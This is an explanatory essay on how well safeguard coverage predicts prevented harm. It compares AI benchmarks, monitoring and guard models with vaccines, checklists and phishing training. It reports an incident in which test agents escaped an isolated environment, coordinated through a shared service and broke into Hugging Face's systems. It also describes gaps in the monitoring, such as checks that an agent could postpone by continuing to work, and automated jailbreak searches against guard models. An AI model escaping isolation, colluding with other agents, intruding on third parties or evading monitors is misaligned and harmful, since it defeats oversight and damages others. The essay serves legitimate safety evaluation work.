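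An AI company could make BP's mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives offensive replies and treating a decline as evidence that its agents will not break into other computers. Whether companies are likely to make this mistake depends on which risks their tests cover.

### Tests for known risks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, standard tests that researchers use to compare models. It sorts the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one covers and how well they understand it.

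| Category | What the benchmarks look for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Established risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of prompts known to get past safeguards | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New ways of producing a familiar kind of failure, for example with automatically generated attacks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but rarely treated as safety risks, such as errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
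| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody had anticipated, such as herd behaviour among several models | 2 |

About four-fifths of the benchmarks are therefore in the first category. Yu and colleagues argue that this creates blind spots, because a developer can improve a model's results on anticipated risks while leaving it vulnerable to others.

The imbalance is partly built into benchmarks, because once researchers have discovered a new failure and written a repeatable test for it, the failure is known and the test belongs in the first row. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company, when it identifies a way in which a model misbehaves, often builds a fixed set of tasks to track that behaviour in later models. Such tests are useful for checking whether an old problem has returned. The count also leaves out methods that aren't benchmarks, including open-ended red-teaming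 and monitoring of real use, which are better suited to finding unexpected problems. More worryingly, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review specify which risks they leave out, so someone who reads a high score on one of the others may not realise how narrow the test is.

OpenAI had such a surprise in 2026, when its staff began using a model built to work on a task for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited use. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, so tests designed for short tasks covered less of its behaviour than they had for earlier models. Coverage can therefore fall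 even if a developer keeps running every test it has.

### Languages

Language is another common gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Public tests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English.

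Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test of models' safeguards with public bodies from the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Canada, Kenya, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering five categories of harm, into ten languages. The safeguards were consistently weakest against jailbreaks, especially in languages other than English.

The exercise also showed that the AI model grading the answers differed substantially from human experts in several languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. A developer that translates its tests and has a model grade them can therefore report that it covers Telugu without knowing whether its safeguards work in that language. Translation can also change a prompt's meaning, and translated tests miss harms that have no English equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum adds that nobody yet knows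 whether the weaker performance comes from the models, the filters around them, or both, which makes it harder to choose a remedy.

How serious the gap is depends on the kind of risk. If the concern is that a chatbot might respond badly to a person in distress, languages with many users should count for more, and covering 20 major languages could protect most people. But an attacker can translate a request into whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so the thousands of untested languages matter even if they make up very little of ordinary traffic.

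### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using isolated virtual computers that were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents based on an unreleased research model found a way out through a service the computers used to install software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the same service to leave each other messages and share what they had found. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

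Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, a week after the agents gained extensive access, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. They ran on many of its largest training runs and on a "significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the monitoring had focused on coding use, with less attention to research. The company had also left off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to remove filters that block answers, but a weaker reason to do without monitors, which can run during a test without changing its result.

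The missing safeguards appear to have been effective. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than 100-fold in these tests. It also concluded that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In the simple model, *e* was probably high but *c* was zero, so their product was zero.

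That conclusion warrants caution for two reasons. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour, so replaying the same incident is an easy test. An alert also might not have been enough. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

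The incident also shows that traffic volume is a poor indicator of risk. Anthropic's gap on its contractor platforms involved a vast amount of traffic, mostly from people doing ordinary paid work, and apparently did no harm. OpenAI's gap was probably much smaller by volume, yet it led to a break-in at another company. That traffic came from highly capable agents that OpenAI had told to exploit software, with less protection than a customer's chatbot would have had.

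OpenAI then widened its coverage, with broader requirements for more capable models. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in an evaluation. For its more capable Astra models, it requires monitoring of all other tool use as well. The technology news site Diario TI reports that by late October the company was also monitoring all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

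A September case is better evidence for the new system than the replay, because nobody had designed the monitors with that case in mind. During training, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

Even with wider coverage, some alerts get a faster response than others. According to Diario TI, false alarms are so frequent that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Other alerts wait until working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. The monitoring also had gaps in areas OpenAI had counted as covered. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system as it stood before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was meant to check may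 have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the check indefinitely by continuing to work. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these weaknesses.

### Weighting coverage by risk

An obvious repair is to count each setting by how much harm could come from it, not by how much use it gets. Let *r*ᵢ be setting *i*'s share of all the harm that AI would add if there were no safeguards, and *c*ᵢ the coverage in that setting. Then:

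risk-weighted coverage = *r*₁*c*₁ + *r*₂*c*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*c*ₙ

If effectiveness and substitution are the same everywhere, multiplying this figure by *e* · (1 − *s*) gives the share of the added harm that the safeguard prevents.

The table below describes a hypothetical developer. The risk column compares the expected harm from the same amount of use in each setting.

| Setting | Share of use | Coverage | Relative risk | Share of total risk |
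|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 90% | 98% | 1 | 23% |
| Coding agents | 9.9% | 90% | 10 | 25% |
| Internal tests of unreleased models | 0.1% | 0% | 2,000 | 51% |

Ordinary coverage is 97%, but risk-weighted coverage is 46%. Extending the safeguard to the internal tests would raise ordinary coverage by 0.1 percentage points and risk-weighted coverage by 51 percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 2,000, which in practice would be a guess. Risk-weighted coverage would be 85% if the true value were 200 and 8% if it were 20,000. A regulator could not reasonably set a target for a measure this uncertain, and a company that wanted a good score could choose a convenient estimate. The order of priorities is much more stable. Even at 200, the internal tests are the largest remaining gap, about twice the size of the gap in coding agents. Rough weights can therefore be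 good enough for deciding where to add the next safeguard, even when they are too rough for grading a company. OpenAI's rule that stronger models need more monitoring likewise requires only a ranking of models by capability.

In road safety, belt use in potentially fatal crashes is a measure of coverage weighted by risk. It was about 65% when belt use observed at the roadside was about 90%. Calculating it requires a count of the people killed, a record of whether each wore a belt, and a separate estimate of how well belts work. The count is large, at thousands of deaths a year. AI developers have no comparable record of harms that shows which safeguards were running in each case. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish minor harms from severe ones, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their severity scale. The same researchers suggest adjusting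 test results for how common each type of request is, which would supply another part of the risk weighting.

The weights must also stay valid after the safeguard is in place. They mostly do for accidents, because crashes are not aimed at people without seat belts, but attackers look for gaps. If a developer protects nine languages and leaves a tenth open, attempts will tend to move to the tenth, and weights based on last year's attempts will make coverage look better than it is. In the extreme case where every attacker can find and use the weakest route, only coverage of that route matters. The Frontier Model Forum's advice reflects this difference. The Forum suggests testing high-priority languages in full and others more lightly, setting priorities by factors such as the number of speakers and the presence of threat actors. For jailbreaks, however, it recommends covering a broader range,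 because an attacker can use a language that has few ordinary users.

A more basic requirement is knowing that a setting or risk exists. A failure nobody has thought of gets a weight of zero, so leaving it uncovered does not lower the score. Before July, a risk-weighted figure for OpenAI's monitoring would have included the danger from agents cooperating across separate tests only if someone had thought to list it.

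Developers can look for what their weights omit. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems, which may expose routes that the designers missed. Its monitoring starts with inexpensive classifiers, and Diario TI reports that the company sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to a more thorough reviewer. Because the sample is random, it can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers weren't designed to detect, if the reviewer recognises them. Sampling works best for failures that recur. A failure that happened 60 times would have about a 95% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, compared with 5% for one that happened once.

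## When safeguards in place reduce harm and when they do little

Increasing coverage prevents harm only if the safeguard works once it is in place. Some safeguards work so reliably that coverage alone predicts the benefit well. Others have reached nearly everyone they were meant for, with little sign that harm fell.

### Measles vaccination

For measles vaccination, coverage is a good proxy. Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its *basic reproduction number*, *R*₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share *p* of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects *R*₀ · (1 − *p*) others. Outbreaks die out when this number is below 1, which happens when:

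*p* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

The usual estimate of *R*₀ for measles is 12 to 18, so between 91.7% and 94.4% of people have to be immune. Not everyone who gets the vaccine becomes immune. Two doses are 97% effective, according to *Measles Vaccine Recommendations* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The coverage needed is the threshold divided by 0.97, or about 95% for an *R*₀ of 12 and 97% for an *R*₀ of 18. The World Health Organization asks for at least 95% coverage with two doses, according to The Straits Times' *WHO sounds alarm as measles fight falters*.

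The benefit of immunity isn't proportional to coverage, because immune people also protect the people around them. For a disease with an *R*₀ of 15, each case infects 1.5 others if 90% of people are immune, so the outbreak grows. If 95% are immune, each case infects only 0.75 others and the outbreak dies out. AI safeguards rarely have this extra benefit, since a filter on one model doesn't prevent misuse of another.

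The 95% target is approximate. If two doses are 95% effective, as *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* (2020) assumes, the coverage needed rises to between 96% and 99%. *R*₀ also varies from place to place. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) fitted a model of measles transmission to 172 antibody surveys from 57 countries. Only 22 of its estimates fell between 12 and 18, and 129 were lower. The median for surveys from 2011 to 2019 was about 5, for which 83% coverage would be enough. Some of this variation is probably error, since six estimates were below 1, which would mean that measles cannot spread even where nobody is immune.

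Mahatole and Santhosh report in *Global measles deaths fall to historic low in 2025, WHO says* that estimated measles cases fell from 37.8 million in 2000 to 9.8 million in 2025, and deaths from about 769,000 to 72,000. Vaccination probably doesn't account for the whole fall in deaths. On these figures, the share of cases that ended in death also dropped, from 2.0% to 0.7%, and better nutrition and medical care are likely reasons. If that share had stayed the same, about 200,000 people would have died in 2025. Case numbers are therefore a better outcome measure for the vaccine than deaths.

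Coverage also predicts that outbreaks will continue. In 2025, 84% of the world's children got a first dose and 77% got a second, which leaves 7% with one dose only. *Vaccination Coverage for Routine Vaccines and Herd Immunity Levels* (2021) estimates the share of children protected by multiplying each group by the effectiveness of its doses. One dose is about 93% effective, according to CDC's *Questions About Measles*, so the calculation is:

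(7% × 0.93) + (77% × 0.97) = 81%

With an *R*₀ of 12 and 81% of people immune, each case would infect more than two others. That year, 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks.

The WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India, fits less well. Libnanews' *Rougeole* (2026) gives its coverage as 96% for the first dose and 93% for the second. By the same calculation, about 93% of children are protected, enough to stop outbreaks if *R*₀ is 12. Yet the region had an estimated 4.6 million cases, or 47% of the world total. Its large population accounts for some of this. The coverage figures also include only children due for routine vaccination, and anyone who missed a dose in earlier years can still catch measles. Some districts can have low coverage even when the regional average is high, and reported coverage is sometimes false.

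Despite such exceptions, health officials can usually learn a lot from coverage, because a dose has much the same effect wherever a nurse gives it. A Cochrane review of clinical studies, summarised in the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, put the effectiveness of two doses at 96%, close to the CDC's figure. The virus has also not evolved to escape the vaccine, so an old estimate of effectiveness still holds.

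Officials also track measles itself. More than 760 laboratories tested over 500,000 samples in 2024, according to Zawya's *Measles deaths down 88% since 2000, but cases surge*. A country loses its measles elimination status if a chain of infection lasts at least 12 months, regardless of its coverage figures, and the United States lost its status this way in November 2026. The tracking is far from complete. If the model used by Fu and colleagues is right, countries typically reported only about 1% of their cases to the WHO. But a long outbreak is hard to miss, so a misleading coverage figure is likely to be discovered eventually.

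### Surgical checklists

Early results for surgical checklists were also striking. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied a 19-item WHO checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. The surgical team reads it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Its items include confirming the patient's identity, checking that antibiotics were given on time and counting the sponges. Deaths and complications both fell by more than a third after the hospitals introduced it. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

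From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required every hospital to report publicly the share of operations in which staff used a surgical safety checklist. Hospitals reported 92% for spring 2010 and at least 98% afterwards. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjusting for patients' age, health and type of operation, they found no significant change in deaths or complications.

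| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Ratio for deaths (95% confidence interval) | 0.53 (0.35 to 0.82) | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Ratio for complications (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.74) | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

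A ratio below 1 means an improvement, and the confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. Haynes and colleagues published P values (0.003 for deaths and below 0.001 for complications) but no intervals, so the intervals in their column are rough calculations from their rates and patient numbers. Urbach and colleagues published odds ratios, which nearly equal ratios of rates when the outcome is this rare.

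The Ontario result rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but its confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth, so it doesn't show that checklists are useless. If the small fall in mortality was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

One explanation for the difference is poor execution. The eight hospitals each had a local project leader, training materials and a visit from the lead investigators. Ontario required no team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. A staff member at each hospital, often a nurse, judged whether the team had completed the checklist, but a team can tick every box without paying attention. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose checklists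 were fully completed and did not fall among the rest. That difference is too large for the checklist to have caused. Staff probably skip items when a patient is in immediate danger, and such patients are more likely to die whether or not the checklist is completed.

Data from the original eight hospitals only partly support the idea that good execution made the difference. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist very plausibly caused that improvement. But at another hospital, 94% of patients received all six steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the researchers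 couldn't measure, might explain this, but so might chance or the staff's awareness that they were in a study.

The Ontario study's short duration is a weaker explanation. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and Haynes and colleagues found their effect in data collected from the first week of use. Both studies could still have missed a slow change in hospital culture over many years.

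Bias in the first study probably explains part of the difference. The study had no comparison hospitals, and its eight sites had agreed to take part in a safety project. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not an observer was in the room, which suggests that being watched did not cause it, but everyone knew about the project, and that may still have affected the results. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the most like Ontario's, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.18). The Ontario study also compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, but surgical results tend to improve over time, so this design was more likely to exaggerate the checklist's benefit than to hide it.

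Ontario's patients were also at lower risk on average, since 61% of them went home the same day. This doesn't explain much, because the death rate among those who stayed in hospital fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a change that was also not statistically significant. The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures because they come from administrative records that miss many complications.

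In a response published by Longwoods, people who had led the checklist's introduction in Toronto criticised the Ontario study's methods and worried that its publication would harm patients. The first study probably overstated how much a checklist helps a well-equipped hospital, and many Ontario teams probably used the checklist perfunctorily. Neither the two studies nor a compliance figure of 98% can show how much each factor contributed.

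### Effective coverage

Global health researchers use a measure called *effective coverage* to deal with this problem. It combines need, use and quality. Need determines who counts, and the other two are multiplied:

effective coverage = share of people in need who use the service × quality of the service

Quality here is the share of the possible health gain that the service delivers. Suppose 1,000 people have high blood pressure, 600 of them take medicine for it, and the treatment achieves half of the possible health gain. Ordinary coverage is 60%, but effective coverage is 30%. A clinic can't raise either figure by treating people with normal blood pressure, because both figures include only people who need treatment.

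For measles, the 81% calculated above is close to effective coverage, since nearly every child needs the vaccine. In the simple model of AI misuse, the equivalent is *c* · *e*.

Quality is usually the hardest part to measure. Ontario's hospitals could count completed checklists, but the published figures did not measure how well teams carried them out. Multiplying coverage by a guess at quality gives a number that only looks more informative than coverage alone.

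### Phishing training

A randomised trial avoids much of this guesswork because it compares people who get a safeguard with similar people who don't. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The trial tested training against phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password.

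For eight months, a hospital's security staff sent 19,789 employees one fake phishing email a month. Employees in four randomly chosen groups saw a training page if they clicked the link, and those in a fifth group saw an ordinary error message. The training groups had 9.5% lower odds of clicking in later months (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%), and their click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower.

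That effect is real but small, and an attacker often needs only one employee to click. If an attacker emails 20 people who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks is still 82%.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2% of recipients clicked on a fake warning about their login account, while 31% clicked on a fake notice about vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation notice one month and the login warning the next would see clicks fall by about 94% even if its training had no effect. Without an untrained comparison group, its managers could easily credit the training for the drop.

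The employees also had to take a security course every year, and on average 84% were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently people had taken the course and whether they clicked. This part of the study was not randomised, and because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, it can't rule out a small benefit that lasts for years. Still, this is evidence that the completion rate, which an auditor can easily check, is a poor guide to how likely staff are to fall for an attack.

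The training did so little partly because people barely looked at it. More than half of the sessions lasted under 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. Earlier laboratory studies found larger benefits, but their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material. The training also reached only those who had just clicked, typically about 10% of staff per exercise, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months.

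Requiring people to finish the training might not solve the problem. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who received one but didn't complete it. For static pages of advice, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Neither comparison was randomized, and people had to fail several tests before they could complete several sessions, so the second result may reflect who those people were. Still, that result doesn't support raising completion rates without checking what the training does.

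Ho and colleagues studied one organisation. They measured clicks on fake emails, which are themselves a proxy, and did not measure the actual outcome, break-ins.

### Safeguards on language models

Some AI safeguards also have full coverage and almost no effect. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small, older model whose weights are public. Every safeguard applied to every prompt, so coverage was 100%. For each safeguard, they took 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and ran an automated search for wordings that would get past it. They repeated this three times, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard, and had another AI model judge whether each answer was harmful.

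With no added safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded (95% confidence interval, 69% to 79%). A *guard model*, a separate language model that checks whether each prompt and answer breaks a safety policy, cut this to 3%. Another safeguard, which compares the model's answers to several slightly altered copies of a prompt, lowered the success rate to 65%. The other five left it between 72% and 75%, within the confidence interval for the unprotected model. These included a filter for unusual text, detectors that read the model's internal activity and an instruction reminding the model to refuse.

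| Safeguards in place | Harmful attempts that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| Comparison of altered copies | 65% | 20% |
| Each of the other five | 72–75% | 8–39% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model lowered the success rate by about one percentage point and more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. But a developer that reported its number of safeguards would look best using this combination, even though it is nearly useless to customers.

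Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a weaker automated method that used a thirtieth of the search effort. It succeeded in 22% of attempts against the unprotected model and 19% against the guard model. The guard model stopped 96% of the attempts that would have succeeded under the first method, but apparently only about an eighth under the second. This comparison may somewhat understate the guard model's effect, because the search against a protected model was designed to start from wordings already found against the unprotected one.

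The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can also be a misleading measure of the harm it prevents. On a second model, Llama 2, one of the internal detectors blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%). Almost none of those would have worked without the detector, because the model itself refused them. A developer that counted blocked prompts as prevented harm would have credited the detector with protection that came from the model's own training.

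The results may not carry over to current commercial systems, which use much larger models and safeguards that their developers have tuned together. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable safeguards to block only about 1% of ordinary instructions. A stricter setting would have stopped more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. The AI judge made errors, but they were too small to explain a gap between 74% and 3%. The study does establish that safeguards with identical coverage can range in effectiveness from almost nothing to 96%.

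### What makes coverage informative

Coverage best predicts a safeguard's benefit when the safeguard does about the same thing each time it is used. A measles dose protects a child even if the nurse gives it without enthusiasm, but a surgical checklist may protect nobody if the team recites it without listening. An automated filter is more like the vaccine, because it applies the same test to every prompt. Safeguards that rely on people are more like the checklist. Monitoring coverage, for example, does not measure whether reviewers read alerts carefully or dismiss them after a few seconds.

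A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on whether the threat adapts. The measles vaccine's effectiveness changes little from year to year because the virus doesn't adapt to evade it. People who write phishing emails, however, can switch to a more tempting subject, and people who attack AI models can try another method. An effectiveness figure for an AI safeguard therefore applies to specific attacks at the time of measurement, and developers have to keep measuring it if they want to use coverage to estimate how much harm they prevent.

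Safeguards work better against people who make no effort to get around them. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B unaltered, only 7% succeeded without an added safeguard, and none succeeded with a guard model. A developer that extends such protection to more of its products can expect to stop most casual misuse. The same increase in coverage is much weaker evidence of protection against determined attackers, whose attacks on the model without the added safeguard succeeded 74% of the time.

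## What safety tests show about safeguards in use

Developers usually estimate a safeguard's effectiveness by sending harmful prompts to a protected model and counting the harmful answers. A test that produces no harmful answers can be strong evidence against common failures, but it is weak evidence against rare ones. This evidence applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### What a clean test rules out

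Suppose a protected model gives a harmful answer to a share *f* of harmful prompts, and each of *n* prompts is an independent trial. The chance that the model passes every one is:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing them all, as Kaur calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

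The same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a clean result. Setting (1 − *f*)⁵²⁰ equal to 5% gives *f* = 0.57%, or one in 174. A developer whose model passes all 520 prompts can therefore be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.57% of prompts of this kind. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts approximates this bound. Attackers can keep trying, though. At a failure rate of 0.57%, someone who sends 120 independent prompts has an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

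| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur looked at eight published test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence if no failures occur. The largest has 2,100, too few to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence. Kaur treats 100,000 independent prompts as a practical limit, and even a test that large would miss a one-in-100,000 failure 37% of the time. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons is that rare, because the base rates are largely unmeasured.

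Kaur also thinks critics go too far when they call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safeguard fails on 1% of prompts or only 0.5%. The chance of 520 clean results is 0.5% in the first case and 7.4% in the second, so a clean test favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1.

At the higher pair of rates, even a test with one failure favours the better safeguard by about 7 to 1, because the worse one would fail about five times on average. Kaur correctly describes a test with no failures as stronger evidence than a test with one at these rates, but both results favour the better safeguard. One failure in 520 prompts is therefore not a sign of an unusually poor safeguard, though the developer should still fix the failure if the harm is serious.

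Comparing two models takes more data than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%. A developer can therefore have good evidence that its safeguard rarely fails without having good evidence that it works better than last year's.

### Related prompts

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many prompts from a few templates. A model that refuses to write a fake email from one bank will probably also refuse when the prompt names a different bank, so the second prompt adds little information. If prompts come in families of average size *m*, and the results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is roughly:

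*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much information as 153 independent prompts. A test with no failures would then put an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate, instead of 0.57%.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of methods for detecting jailbreaks, has 23 sets of results that all draw on the same 200 harmful goals. Because of this overlap, they provide only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent sets, so the paper does not report a significance test that counts all 23 separately.

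Kaur gives another example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, and the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of them. This implies a failure rate between 0.3% and 3.1% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out how often a response is harmful, which is the rate that matters to someone using the model.

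### Positive controls

A clean result from a safety test means little if the test would have missed harmful output anyway. Laboratories check for this with a *positive control*, a sample that should test positive if the test works. For an AI safety test, the control is a model that testers already know can produce the harmful output.

Kaur shows why this matters with a hypothetical red team that breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. Each trial is a whole campaign, not a single prompt, because an expert who sends 100 prompts adapts each one to the last answer. If a campaign fails to break a system, the evidence favours the system being acceptable by 9 to 1. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model fails on 0.05% of prompts rather than 0.1%. But if the team instead broke acceptable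 systems 85% of the time, a failed campaign would favour the system being acceptable by only 1.5 to 1.

The team's success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that figure alone does not determine how informative a failure by the team is. According to Kaur, developers often have suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against those models. The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable.

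An obvious control for testing a safeguard is the same model with the safeguard turned off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish tests from both before and after they add safeguards, and reports that most publish only one or the other. Without the earlier test, readers can't tell whether the safeguard had any effect.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard model on Vicuna-7B, none of the 100 unaltered requests succeeded. But 93 of them also failed without the guard model, so the result depends on only the other seven. Blocking all seven is compatible with a failure rate of up to 35%, so the guard model's effectiveness could be as low as 65%. If 74 of the requests had succeeded without the guard model, as happened in the stronger attack, blocking them all would have put its effectiveness at 96% or higher.

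A control can make a test look more sensitive than it is if the model under test detects that it is being tested and the control model does not.

### From test prompts to real requests

A model could pass every prompt in a test and still fail on every request written in a style the test doesn't include. If 2% of real harmful requests use that style, the model fails on 2% of them, and if 90% do, it fails on 90%. The test result is the same in both cases, so a developer can't use it alone to put an upper limit on the failure rate in real use. That also requires a *linking assumption* about how the test prompts relate to real requests.

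If each kind of request fails equally often in the test and in use, and no kind is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the test rate. An upper bound of 0.57% in the test then becomes 5.7% in use. These assumptions no longer hold once attackers find a method that the test omits, which is a real possibility because most safety benchmarks cover only known risks with fixed triggers.

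Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, though their designers did not intend them to. They might still resemble what attackers send, but nobody can check because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

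Tests can also differ from real use in form. In a post on 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss harm that develops over a conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A person may get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Anthropic also said that test results can change with minor choices, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice question, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

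### Correcting for how common each request is

Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment for one difference between tests and use. A benchmark may include equal numbers of prompts about self-harm and sexual content even if users ask about one far more often than the other. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are:

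calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their four results do not match their formula. For violence and extremism, the model refused 80.6% of requests and the prevalence was 0.79%, so the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³. The table below gives all four.

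| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Recalculated frequency | Printed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻² |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

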